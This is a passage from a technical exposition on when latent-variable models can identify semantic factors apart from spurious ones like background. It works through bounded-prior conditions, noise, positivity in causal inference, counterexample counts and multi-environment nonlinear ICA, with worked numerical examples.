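with the mirror image for v < s − 0.1. (Rounding off the corners makes the map smooth.) The map is invertible if v′ = v, and with a matching decoder and g′(s′) = 2s′ the rival fits all the training data. Now take a photograph with s = 0.2 and v = 0.9 from a new domain. The rival gives it s′ = 0.5 and predicts a score of 1.0 instead of 0.4.

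So the identification guarantee covers only the support of the training prior. In the band example, whether the prior has full support also depends on how v is defined. If v is replaced by the deviation from the usual room, v″ = 10(v − s), the new variable is uniform between −1 and 1 for every s. In the coordinates (s, v″), the prior is constant on a rectangle, so its logarithm has zero derivatives and the bounded-prior condition holds exactly. Theorem 5 then applies to the same photographs and identifies s. But it does not cover a photograph with s = 0.2 and v = 0.9, which would need v″ = 7, outside the rectangle. A user who expects unusual rooms therefore needs a training prior with full support over the rooms that will occur.

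If the band has zero width, however, so that v = s exactly, each piece of furniture appears in only one room, and a rival model with s′ = v fits everything. With a width of 0.1 on either side, that model's predictions have an error variance of about 0.013. This rules it out in principle, but with label noise of variance 1, detecting the error would take many photographs.

### The proof for vanishing noise

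The derivative bounds matter when the noise variance shrinks to zero, since the proof then approximates the blurred quantities instead of inverting the blur.

Let the noise μ have mean zero and total variance σ², the sum of the variances over all dimensions of x. The density of noisy photographs is the average of r(x − μ) over the noise. A Taylor expansion around x gives

p(x) = r(x) + ½ E[μᵀ ∇²r(x) μ] + terms of order σ³.

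The first-order term is zero because the noise has mean zero. Expanding p(x)E[y|x] in the same way and dividing by p(x) gives

E[y|x] = G(x) + E[(μ·∇log r)(μ·∇G)] + ½ E[μᵀ ∇²G μ] + terms of order σ³.

The middle term arises because a noisy photograph x could have come from several noiseless ones, and common photographs are more likely sources than rare ones. The best guess for the source therefore lies slightly towards the region where r is larger, and the expected label shifts with it. The shift is larger where log r is steeper.

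Up to terms of order σ³, the errors satisfy

|p(x) − r(x)| ≤ ½σ² r(x) (|∇log r|² + ‖∇²log r‖),

|E[y|x] − G(x)| ≤ σ² (|∇log r| |∇G| + ½‖∇²G‖).

The slope and curvature of log r depend on both the prior and the curvature of the decoder, so the theorem bounds the derivatives of log p and of f. The upper bound on the density enters through the factor r(x) in the first line. If all these quantities stay within fixed bounds, both errors shrink in proportion to σ². As σ² goes to zero, two models with the same p(x, y) must have r = r′ and G = G′, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

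A rival from the discussion of known noise offers a check on the expansion. In that example s and v were normal with correlation 0.5, the label was 2s + ν, and the rival assumed noiseless measurements. With a true noise variance of 0.01 per measurement, the rival's semantic variable contained a leak of about 0.007v. The slope of log p in the direction of s is −(s − 0.5v)/0.75, so the expansion predicts

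E[y|x] ≈ 2x₁ − 0.02 (x₁ − 0.5x₂)/0.75 ≈ 1.973x₁ + 0.013x₂.

The ratio of the coefficients is 0.007, as expected. For a general correlation ρ between furniture and room, the same expansion gives a leak of about 0.01ρ/(1 − ρ²) when the leak is small, so the leak grows faster than linearly in ρ. The correlation affects the leak through the slope of the log-prior.

### Finite noise

Real noise does not vanish, so Liu and colleagues also prove a version for noise of a given size, their Theorem 17. It uses a weaker relation between two models, *δ-semantic-dependency*, which tolerates an error δ. The relation holds if some map Φ between the factors of the two models, invertible and continuous in both directions, meets these requirements:

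- Matching factors give the same distribution of photographs.
- The labelling functions nearly agree: |g(s) − g′(Φ_S(s, v))| ≤ δ for every s and v.
- Changing v alone moves Φ_S(s, v) by at most δ.

Unlike semantic-identification, the relation does not require Φ to carry one prior to the other. Theorem 17 states that two models with the same p(x, y) are δ-semantic-dependent for every

δ ≥ σ² b_f² (2B₁b_g + c_g + 3d b_f c_f b_g).

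Here b_f is the largest slope of f⁻¹, the farthest the factors can move per unit change in the photograph. B₁ bounds the slope of the log-prior, and b_g is the largest slope of g. The constants c_f and c_g bound the second derivatives of f and g, and d is the total number of dimensions in s and v.

The formula follows from the error bound for E[y|x]. Each model's G differs from E[y|x] by at most half of the right-hand side. Since the models share the same E[y|x], G and G′ differ by at most the full right-hand side. To limit the leak, the theorem also assumes that g is steep enough that two values of s one unit apart have scores at least two units apart. If switching between two rooms changes G′ by at most 2δ, it can change the learned semantic factor by at most δ.

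For a worked example, let f be the identity, so that the photograph consists of two measurements, s and v plus noise. Then b_f = 1 and c_f = 0. Let g(s) = 2s, which gives b_g = 2 and c_g = 0 and is just steep enough. With total noise variance σ² = 0.01 and a log-prior slope of at most 5,

δ = 0.01 × (2 × 5 × 2) = 0.2.

The derivation drops terms of order σ³, which is 0.001 here, so a safe value lies just above 0.2. If s runs from 0 to 1, a change of room alone could move the learned s′ by up to about a fifth of its range. The deconvolution proof shows that the leak is exactly zero if the noise is normal with a known variance.

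The formula also gives a weaker guarantee as the number of dimensions grows, because the noise variance adds up over them. With the standard deviation of 0.03 per pixel in Liu and colleagues' digit model, the total variance over 784 pixels is 0.71. Counting only noise along the model's 150 hidden dimensions still gives 0.14, which is 14 times the value in the example. A curved decoder adds a term that grows with d. Categorical labels fit the steepness assumption poorly, because two lists of class probabilities are never more than √2 apart, so s can span at most 0.71 in these units.

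### Taken literally, the condition excludes normal priors

If log p ≥ −B₀ everywhere, the density is at least exp(−B₀), so the total probability is at least exp(−B₀) times the volume of the latent space. Since the total probability is 1, the volume is at most exp(B₀). Therefore s and v must lie in a space of finite volume, which rules out every prior on the whole real line or plane.

The normal distribution does not meet this condition. For two independent standard normal factors, log p equals −(s² + v²)/2 plus a constant, so it has no lower bound, and its slope grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. Only the upper bound and the bound on second derivatives hold. Yet Liu and colleagues implement their models with a multivariate normal prior that has zero means and a learned covariance matrix.

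Replacing each factor by its percentile rank maps the space to a square, but this does not help if the factors are correlated. With positive correlation, the density of the two ranks grows without limit in the corners where both are high or both are low, and falls to zero in the other two. If the factors are independent, the ranks are uniform, but the decoder has to undo the mapping, so its derivatives grow without limit near the edges of the square.

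The conclusions survive to different degrees.

Nothing changes when the noise is known and has a non-zero characteristic function, because a normal density is positive everywhere and the deconvolution proof requires only that.

As the noise vanishes, the errors still go to zero at any fixed photograph, because the derivatives of a normal log-density are finite there. The rate is the same across any bounded region, though not across the whole space. This is enough for G = G′ everywhere.

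With finite noise and a normal prior, Theorem 17 gives no finite δ because B₁ is infinite. A local version of the result still holds, since the error bounds apply to each photograph separately. For two independent standard normal factors, the slope of the log-prior is at most 5 within a distance of 5 from the centre, and only about 4 photographs in a million fall outside that region. If the rival's prior is no steeper there, δ = 0.2 applies within the region.

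Correlation makes the local version much worse. If s and v have a correlation of 0.99, the slope reaches 50 at five standard deviations across the narrow direction of the prior, and δ rises to 2. Under the same prior, full support can also mean little in practice. A desk in a bedroom, at s = 1 and v = −1, has a positive density, as the deconvolution proof requires, but it is about 10⁴³ times lower than the density of a desk in a workspace, at s = 1 and v = 1. Any real data set would therefore look like the band.

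The error bound for E[y|x] can fail near the edge of a finite space. Let s and v be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with f the identity and g(s) = 2s as before. The log-prior has slope zero, so the bound is zero. But the true source of a photograph with x₁ = 0 must have s ≥ 0, so with normal noise of variance 0.005 per measurement, the expected score is about 0.11 instead of 0. The Taylor expansion fails because the density jumps at the edge. The formula for δ therefore applies only to photographs that lie several noise standard deviations inside the space. The vanishing-noise conclusion still holds, since this margin shrinks with the noise and continuity covers the edge itself.

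### Comparison with positivity in causal inference

Causal inference has a similar condition, called *positivity* or overlap. The typical task in causal inference is to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome from data where the treatment was not randomly assigned. A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Positivity means that every treatment has a positive probability at every confounder value that occurs. If the furniture is the treatment, the room is the confounder and the score is the outcome, then positivity is the same condition as full support.

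The failures are also similar. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) considers data in which the treatment determines the confounder, as in genetic studies that compute a person's ancestry from the same genes whose effects they want to estimate. In the furniture example, this means v = s. A score of 2s then equals αs + βv for every α and β that add up to 2, so a regression has infinitely many solutions. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (Chen, 2026) gives an example where the treatment always equals a standard normal confounder, and the outcome is their sum plus noise. Setting the treatment to 1 would give an average outcome of 1, but a formula that doubles the treatment and ignores the confounder fits the data equally well and gives 2. The two formulas agree on every observed combination and differ elsewhere,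 like the rivals that agree inside the band.

Unlike a confounder, v does not influence the outcome y. If s and v were visible, an analyst who knew this could regress y on s alone, and even a narrow band would be enough to learn g. Full support matters in the latent-variable model because learning g first requires identifying which part of the photograph is s.

The difference between a positive density and a bounded one also has a counterpart in causal inference. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish two versions of overlap for a binary treatment. Let e be the probability of treatment given the confounders. Population overlap, 0 < e < 1, is sufficient to identify the average effect. Strict overlap requires e to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0, and standard estimators need it for their accuracy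 guarantees because their variance contains 1/e and 1/(1 − e). Normal distributions cause trouble here too, because if a single confounder is normal in both the treated and the untreated group, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that strict overlap becomes harder to meet as the number of confounders grows. Strict overlap implies that no classifier can predict the treatment from the confounders with accuracy above 1 − η, however many confounders there are. Suppose that desks and beds are equally common, and that 100 independent, equally informative yes-or-no features describe the room, such as whether it has a rug or a lamp. If the room must never reveal the furniture with more than 95% certainty, a feature that occurs with 50.7% of desks must occur with at least 49.3% of beds.

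The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that measuring more confounders makes it more plausible that the analyst has missed none, but also makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. The latent-variable model faces the same trade-off. Since f must be bijective, v has to contain everything in the photograph that s leaves out, and every added detail of the room makes the furniture easier to predict.

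The usual positivity conditions in causal inference are also stronger than necessary. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), a positive probability for each treatment given the confounder is enough for a standard adjustment, even if some combinations of all the variables never occur. But without any positivity constraint, most effects are unidentifiable. According to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026), finding necessary positivity conditions remains an open problem. Extra assumptions can sometimes compensate when positivity fails. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) separates the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia by making assumptions about the variables through which they act.

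An analyst can check positivity when the confounders are visible. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) has an example in which only tertiary hospitals used a programme. A table of hospitals by type and programme shows this, whereas a regression would give the effect in tertiary hospitals as if it held for all, without warning. An analyst can't make such a table for s and v, because both are hidden. Inspecting the prior of a fitted model doesn't help either, because a model with full support over s and v″ fits the band perfectly and its prior has no gap.

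## How much variation must each semantic value show?

If every desk is in a workspace and every bed is in a bedroom, we cannot tell from any number of labeled photographs whether the annotators label the furniture or the room. We can tell from the label on a photograph of a desk in a bedroom, because labeling by furniture and labeling by room then give different results. We call a photograph whose room does not match its furniture a *counterexample*.

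The bounded-prior condition requires only that counterexamples have positive density, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. A real training set is finite, and the number of counterexamples it needs depends on the label noise, how strongly the room correlates with the furniture, and the training method.

### When the room rarely disagrees with the furniture

Let s and v each take two equally common values, and let v disagree with s in a share ε of the photographs. Annotators label the furniture but get 10% of the labels wrong at random. A predictor that sees s is then wrong 10% of the time, and a predictor that sees only v is wrong with probability

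0.1(1 − ε) + 0.9ε = 0.1 + 0.8ε.

The advantage of knowing s is the average, per photograph, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two predictors gave to the actual label. It equals

H(0.1 + 0.8ε) − H(0.1),  where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

and its unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. Evidence adds up over photographs, and odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right rule correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats.

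| Share of counterexamples ε | Advantage of s, in nats per photograph | Photographs for average odds of 20 to 1 | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0172 | 174 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.00175 | 1,708 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

Almost all the evidence comes from the counterexamples. At ε = 0.01, each counterexample contributes 1.7 nats on average, and each ordinary photograph about 0.0003. The number of counterexamples therefore matters much more than their share of the photographs, and two are usually enough to decide between these two rules. Noisier labels increase the number needed. If annotators mislabeled 40% of photographs instead of 10%, each counterexample would provide about 1/22 as much evidence.

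The counterexamples must also cover each semantic value. Suppose desks appear in both bedrooms and workspaces, but beds appear only in bedrooms. The desks in bedrooms rule out "label the room" but leave two rules, "label the furniture" and "say bed only for a bed in a bedroom". These differ only for a bed in a workspace, which the data never contain, so varying the room for desks does not make up for never varying it for beds.

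A photograph also has many features besides the type of room, and some will match the label by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates how likely this is for a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and occurs in half of all examples. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), which is 1/16 for five examples and 1/512 for ten. With 1,000 such independent features, about 62 would be constant across five desks and about two across ten. Examples of the other class rule out many of these features, but with only a few desks, several can still match the label by chance.

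### When the room follows the furniture closely

With continuous factors there is no clean division into matching and non-matching photographs, and the correlation ρ between s and v takes over the role of ε. Let s, v and the label noise ν all have variance 1, and suppose an analyst who can see s and v fits the regression

y = β_s s + β_v v + ν

to check that the room has no effect, so that β_v = 0. We can split v into a part that s predicts and a part that it does not, v = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) w, with w independent of s. Only w carries information about β_v, because a change in the predictable part always comes with a change in s that could explain the label just as well. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

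1/√(n(1 − ρ²)),

and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes n = 100/(1 − ρ²) photographs. That is 100 photographs at ρ = 0, 526 at ρ = 0.9 and 5,025 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 it is impossible.

This is the favourable case, since the analyst sees both factors. A latent-variable model, which sees neither, has a harder task.

### Does mixing v into s make prediction noisier?

Liu and colleagues' intuition is that mixing some information about the room into the semantic factor worsens predictions, so the model no longer fits the data.

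The earlier rival, with s′ = s + αv and y = 2s + ν, confirms this when the photographs are clean. With unit variances and correlation ρ, the best prediction from s′ has an extra error variance of

4α²(1 − ρ²)/(1 + α² + 2αρ).

For α = 1 this simplifies to 2(1 − ρ), which is 2 for uncorrelated factors, 0.2 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. Small leaks are much harder to detect. At α = 0.1, reaching average odds of 20 to 1 against the rival takes about 150 photographs when ρ = 0 and about 9,100 when ρ = 0.99. So mixing carries a penalty whenever ρ is below 1, but the penalty can be far smaller than the label noise.

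The intuition fails in two situations. When photographs are noisy, information about the room can improve prediction, as in the earlier example of two measurements with noise variance 0.5. Predicting 2s from the furniture measurement alone gives an error variance of 1.33, while using both measurements gives 1.25. Training a predictor only for accuracy therefore does not encourage it to keep s and v separate.

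The intuition also fails if the learned semantic factor has spare dimensions. Suppose s′ = (s, v₁), where v₁ is some feature of the room, and g′ ignores v₁. This model predicts exactly as well as one with s alone, so predictive performance cannot rule it out.

The proof excludes this model by assuming that g′ is injective, which rules out any g′ that ignores one of its inputs, rather than by comparing prediction errors. The models that Liu and colleagues trained also violate this assumption, so neither the intuition nor the theorem guarantees that the models' surplus dimensions contain no information about the room.

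Liu and colleagues found that their method helped more on PACS, where they pooled several image styles into one training set, than on ImageCLEF-DA. They attribute the difference to the more diverse v for each s in PACS. But the data sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity. Isolating it requires experiments that vary only the share of counterexamples.

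### Why training relies on the room even when the data rule it out

The calculations so far concern the best possible use of the data, but neural networks often do much worse. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks designed so that networks should succeed. In these tasks s determines the label perfectly, the distribution of s never changes, and v is a separate two-valued input that depends on s only through the label.

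Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest data set has four kinds of points, one for each combination of s = ±1 and v = ±1, and the label equals s. A *max-margin classifier* is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On this data set it puts no weight on v, however rare the points with v ≠ s are. Real image classifiers do rely on the background, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two causes that this data set lacks.

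**Geometric skew.** In real data, separating more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains harder cases. The counterexamples are few, so small weights on s are enough for them. A classifier can then use v for the majority and these small weights for the counterexamples, at a lower total cost than classifying everything by s. Let κ be the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone divided by the size needed for all the data, using s only. Apart from some small constants, the weight on v satisfies

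1 − 2√κ ≤ w_v ≤ 1/κ − 1.

If κ = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the usual room for the other one then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 gets the wrong label. If κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. In a test on handwritten digits with an added number that imitated a background colour, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the training correlation grew.

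**Statistical skew.** Gradient descent stops after a finite time, and it removes the weight on v very slowly. For the four-point data set and an exponential loss, we can solve the training equations exactly. Starting from zero weights, after training time t,

w_v = ½ ln[(1 + 2(1 − ε)t)/(1 + 2εt)],  w_s = ½ ln[(1 + 2(1 − ε)t)(1 + 2εt)].

The weight on v levels off at ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), while the weight on s keeps growing logarithmically. With 1% counterexamples, w_v is 43% of w_s at t = 1,000 and 19% at t = 1,000,000. With 10% counterexamples, it is 17% at t = 1,000. The classifier labels every training point correctly throughout, but when w_v is 43% of w_s, a background signal two and a half times as strong as in training would overturn the label.

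To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced data set with two copies of each image, one with a matching v and one with a conflicting v. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, but networks trained on the duplicated version relied more on v, on both digits and CIFAR10 photographs.

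*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) extends the explanation to networks that have to learn a nonlinear s. It analyses a two-layer network trained on examples whose label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. A further input, v, agrees with the label in all but a share ε of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, learns v first and exponentially fast. Most examples are then classified with a comfortable margin and contribute little to further weight updates, which suppresses the learning of s.

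Their theorem applies when ε shrinks faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs. With enough samples to learn s if v were absent, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on ordinary examples and to 0 on counterexamples. Because ε may shrink slowly, the number of counterexamples in the training data can still grow without limit. In the first example, two counterexamples were usually enough to choose between the rules, but that calculation took both rules as given, whereas the network has to discover the right one. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that with a constant ε the network eventually learns s as well, though it does not forget v.

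Large networks can also fit the training data without learning the right rule, by memorising the counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found networks that often classified the minority groups in the training set perfectly. On unseen data, accuracy on the worst group (the combination of class and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy) was below 10% in several cases. The problem was worse in data sets with a stronger correlation and two rare groups than in those with a weaker correlation and one rare group.

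Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found the counterexamples by disturbing the inputs to a trained network. A fixed disturbance flips the network's predictions much more often on memorised examples than on those that follow a shared rule. On Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Rebalancing with the true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

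### Correlated factors without labels

Correlation also affects models that learn from images alone. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, most of them with the six VAE variants that Locatello and colleagues had used. They sampled the training images so that two factors lay close to a line, and varied the spread σ around that line. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, they correlated object size with viewing angle and measured how strongly the learned dimensions mixed the two.

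| Spread σ around the line | Mixing score, size and angle | Median score, uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strongest correlation) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The same trend was weaker on two other data sets. On dSprites the score fell from 0.17 to 0.11, and on MPI3D from 0.20 to 0.16.

Part of the cause is the prior, which assumes that the factors are independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true factors are correlated, such a model can match the data perfectly only by mixing them. A model that keeps them separate fits the data worse by at least the mutual information between them, which for normal factors is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.83 nats per image at ρ = 0.9. By comparison, the label evidence in the first example was 0.0172 nats per photograph at ε = 0.01.

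A model can still recover s despite this result. With normal factors, the pair s′ = s and v′ = (v − ρs)/√(1 − ρ²) is independent and fits perfectly. It counts as mixed because v′ contains s, but s′ depends only on s, so the model is semantic-identified. However, training without labels does not favour this solution. The models that Träuble and colleagues inspected typically used one dimension for movement along the line and another for movement across it, so both factors were spread over both dimensions. Models that learn a correlated prior, such as the CSG, can fit the data without mixing the factors.

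Träuble and colleagues removed much of the mixing using 100 images with known size and angle. They used these images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed dimensions, which cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labeled images, the scores were 0.15 and 0.10, so the extra labels helped little.

### Experiments that vary the share of counterexamples

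Nagarajan and colleagues also ran an experiment where v, here colour, had no link to the label. They coloured photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, and tested only on greenish ones. When 0.1% of the training images were greenish (about 20 of 18,000), a network's accuracy fell by 20% or more. The drop was smaller when the share was 10%. Rarity can therefore be harmful even without a correlation between colour and class. They explain that the difference between the blue and green channels is a nearly full-strength copy of the picture in bluish images and its negative in greenish ones, so a classifier that uses this difference works on the bluish majority but goes wrong on the rest.

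Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold much more finely in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top left corner of most training mazes. The cheese corresponds to s and the corner to v. They varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%, and tested only on mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

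Under standard training, which draws mazes from a fixed mixture, the mice went to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes were counterexamples. A second task, with keys and chests, had a similar threshold. In a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% counterexamples was enough.

The paper also proves that a small share can fail. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that goes wrong only in a share ε of the mazes loses at most ε on average, so training that stops within τ of the best possible reward may settle on that policy whenever ε ≤ τ. The same reasoning applies to the labels of desks and beds. At ε = 0.001, a predictor that uses only the room is within 0.00175 nats of the best one, so training must be more precise than that to distinguish them.

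Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with methods that keep choosing the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, which automatically raises the share of counterexamples. In the corner task, all of these methods worked at a 1% share. The strongest version, which computed the best achievable reward exactly, worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested. Versions that estimated this reward from experience were less reliable, and one did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests.

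Reweighting has a similar effect in image classification. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a reweighting method on handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their class. As the share of digits with mismatched colours falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and 1%, worst-group accuracy falls only from 98.4% to 98.0%, 97.3% and 95.1%. The labels in this experiment contain no errors. If some were wrong, giving rare examples more weight would also give more weight to the mislabelled ones among them.

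All these methods amplify counterexamples that the data already contain. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed the counterexamples entirely, training succeeded only if the method could edit existing mazes to move the cheese away from the corner. For photographs, the missing combinations would likewise have to come from elsewhere, such as altered copies of the images or a data source with desks in bedrooms.

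## How many different environments are needed?

A second source of photographs can supply the desks in bedrooms that the first one lacks. It can also help rule out rival models. Suppose a furniture shop's catalogue and an estate agent's listings show the same kinds of furniture and rooms in different proportions, but a given desk in a given room looks the same in both. Each source is then an environment with its own prior, and the two share a decoder. A rival model has to fit both sources with a single decoder, and the more the sources differ, the fewer rivals can do so.

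If s and v are independent standard normals in one environment, the factors s′ and v′ obtained by the earlier 45-degree rotation are independent too. In a second environment, suppose s and v are still independent, but s has variance 4 and v has variance 1. The covariance of s′ and v′ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a model that requires independent factors within each environment excludes the rotation without any labels. With a linear decoder and normal factors, these two environments determine the factors up to order and scale. Nonlinear decoders allow many more alternative factors, and the known theorems require more environments to exclude them all.

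### Factors that are independent given u

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, gave this idea a general form. Write z = (z₁, …, z_n) for all the factors in s and v together, and let u be an auxiliary variable, such as the index of the environment. The decoder x = f(z) can be any smooth invertible function, and the factors satisfy

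log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + q_n(z_n, u).

The factors are thus independent given u but may be dependent in the pooled data. If desks and workspaces are both common in the catalogue and both rare in the listings, furniture and room are correlated overall, even if neither predicts the other within a source.

Many observed quantities can serve as u, including the time of an observation, the previous observation in a time series, the position of a patch within an image, and a class label. A quantity computed from x itself usually does not work. If x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁, then z₁ = u − z₂, so the factors are not independent given u. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that identifying the factors with such a u would contradict Darmois's result, because u adds no information beyond x.

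Independence given u is not enough, since u might have no effect on the factors at all. The paper therefore adds an *assumption of variability*. For each value of u, collect the first and second derivatives of the log-densities in a list of 2n numbers:

w(z, u) = (q₁′, …, q_n′, q₁″, …, q_n″).

For every z, there must be 2n + 1 values u₀, …, u₂ₙ such that the 2n differences w(z, u_j) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent. This means u must change the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities in 2n independent ways.

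The number 2n comes from counting unknowns. Suppose that a rival model has factors z′, also independent given u, and that each true factor z_i is some function of z′. As in the proof for linear ICA, the mixed second derivative of the rival's log-density with respect to two different factors z′_a and z′_b is then zero. Writing this condition in terms of the true factors gives

Σᵢ [q_i″(z_i, u) · (∂z_i/∂z′_a)(∂z_i/∂z′_b) + q_i′(z_i, u) · ∂²z_i/∂z′_a∂z′_b] = C_ab(z′).

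The right side comes from the stretching of space between the two sets of factors, which does not depend on u, so subtracting the equation for u₀ from the others removes it. This leaves 2n independent linear equations in 2n unknowns (n products of first derivatives and n mixed derivatives), so all the unknowns must be zero. No z_i can then depend on two different rival factors at the same point, and each true factor is a function of just one rival factor. The model is therefore identifiable up to order and rescaling.

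Hyvärinen and colleagues learn such a model by training a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u. With unlimited data, the classifier's output approaches log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the term for how the decoder stretches space cancels in this difference too. In simulations, the method recovered five factors about as well as an earlier method for time series.

The theorem states that 2n + 1 suitable values of u are enough, so the number of environments grows by two with each added factor. The digit model of Liu and colleagues has 150 hidden dimensions, which would mean 301 environments. The theorem does not show that fewer must fail.

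### Subtracting log-densities

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a related theorem for a VAE whose prior depends on u, the *identifiable VAE*. They assume that each factor has a density of the form

p(z_i | u) = [Q_i(z_i)/Z_i(u)] · exp(Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u)), with j = 1, …, k.

This is an exponential family. The functions T_ij, called sufficient statistics, stay the same in every environment, and u acts only through the k parameters λ_ij. For a normal factor with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², and the parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), so k = 2.

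The theorem requires an injective decoder, additive noise whose characteristic function is non-zero almost everywhere, and linearly independent statistics. It also requires nk + 1 values of u for which the nk × nk matrix

L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀))

is invertible. Two models that fit the data exactly are then related as follows, where T lists all nk statistics:

T(z) = A T′(z′) + c,  with A an invertible matrix and c a constant vector.

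The proof is short:

1. Deconvolve, as in the proof of Liu and colleagues. The noiseless photographs then have the same density under both models, for every u.
2. Take logarithms. With J(x) for the decoder's effect on volumes and Z(u) for the product of the Z_i(u), the log-density of a noiseless photograph is

   T(z)·λ(u) − log Z(u) + log Q(z) + log J(x),

   and the rival has the same expression with primes.
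3. Subtract the equation for u₀ from the equation for u_l. The terms log Q and log J disappear on both sides because they do not depend on u:

   T(z)·(λ(u_l) − λ(u₀)) = T′(z′)·(λ′(u_l) − λ′(u₀)) + b_l.

Here b_l is a constant that collects the log Z terms. Stacking the nk equations gives Lᵀ T(z) = L′ᵀ T′(z′) + b, and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The unknown nonlinear decoder has dropped out, leaving a linear relation. Khemakhem and colleagues then show that A cannot mix different factors if each factor has at least two statistics (k ≥ 2) and the functions are smooth enough, or if k = 1 and the single statistic is not monotonic, as with z². In both cases the factors are recovered up to order and rescaling.

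The parameters of s and v must also vary across environments in enough independent directions. If they always rise and fall in the same proportion, every column of L is a multiple of the others, and a hundred environments do no more for identifiability than two. A single varying quantity can be enough if the factors respond to it differently. In one of the paper's examples, two zero-mean normal factors have variances u and u², and any three distinct positive values of u give an invertible L.

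The theorem does not cover discrete observations, such as images whose pixels are only black or white. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The decoder can't be injective in this case because it maps infinitely many factor values to a limited number of observations.

### Two normal factors in five environments

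With two normal factors whose means and variances can both change, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five environments. The following five are enough.

| Environment | Distribution of s | Distribution of v | Log-density of a photograph, minus that in environment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | 0 |
| 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | s − 0.5 |
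| 2 | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 1 | s²/4 − 0.35 |
| 3 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | v − 0.5 |
| 4 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 | v²/4 − 0.35 |

In this example L is diagonal with entries 1, 1/4, 1 and 1/4, so it is invertible. We could estimate the last column from the photographs alone by comparing how common a picture is in two environments. A picture with s = 2 is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as common in environment 1 as in environment 0, whatever the room or decoder.

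A rival model with normal factors s′ and v′ must reproduce these differences, and in such a model every difference is a combination of s′, s′², v′, v′² and a constant. Therefore

s = a s′ + b s′² + c v′ + d v′² + e,

and s² must be a combination of the same kind. If b or d were not zero, s² would contain a fourth power, which is not allowed, so b = d = 0. Then s² contains the product 2ac s′v′, which is not allowed either, so a or c is zero. The true s is thus a rescaled and shifted copy of either s′ or v′, and the same argument works for v. The rival's only freedom is to swap the two factors and change their units. The environments don't reveal which of the two is the semantic one, so someone has to look at the pictures or use labels.

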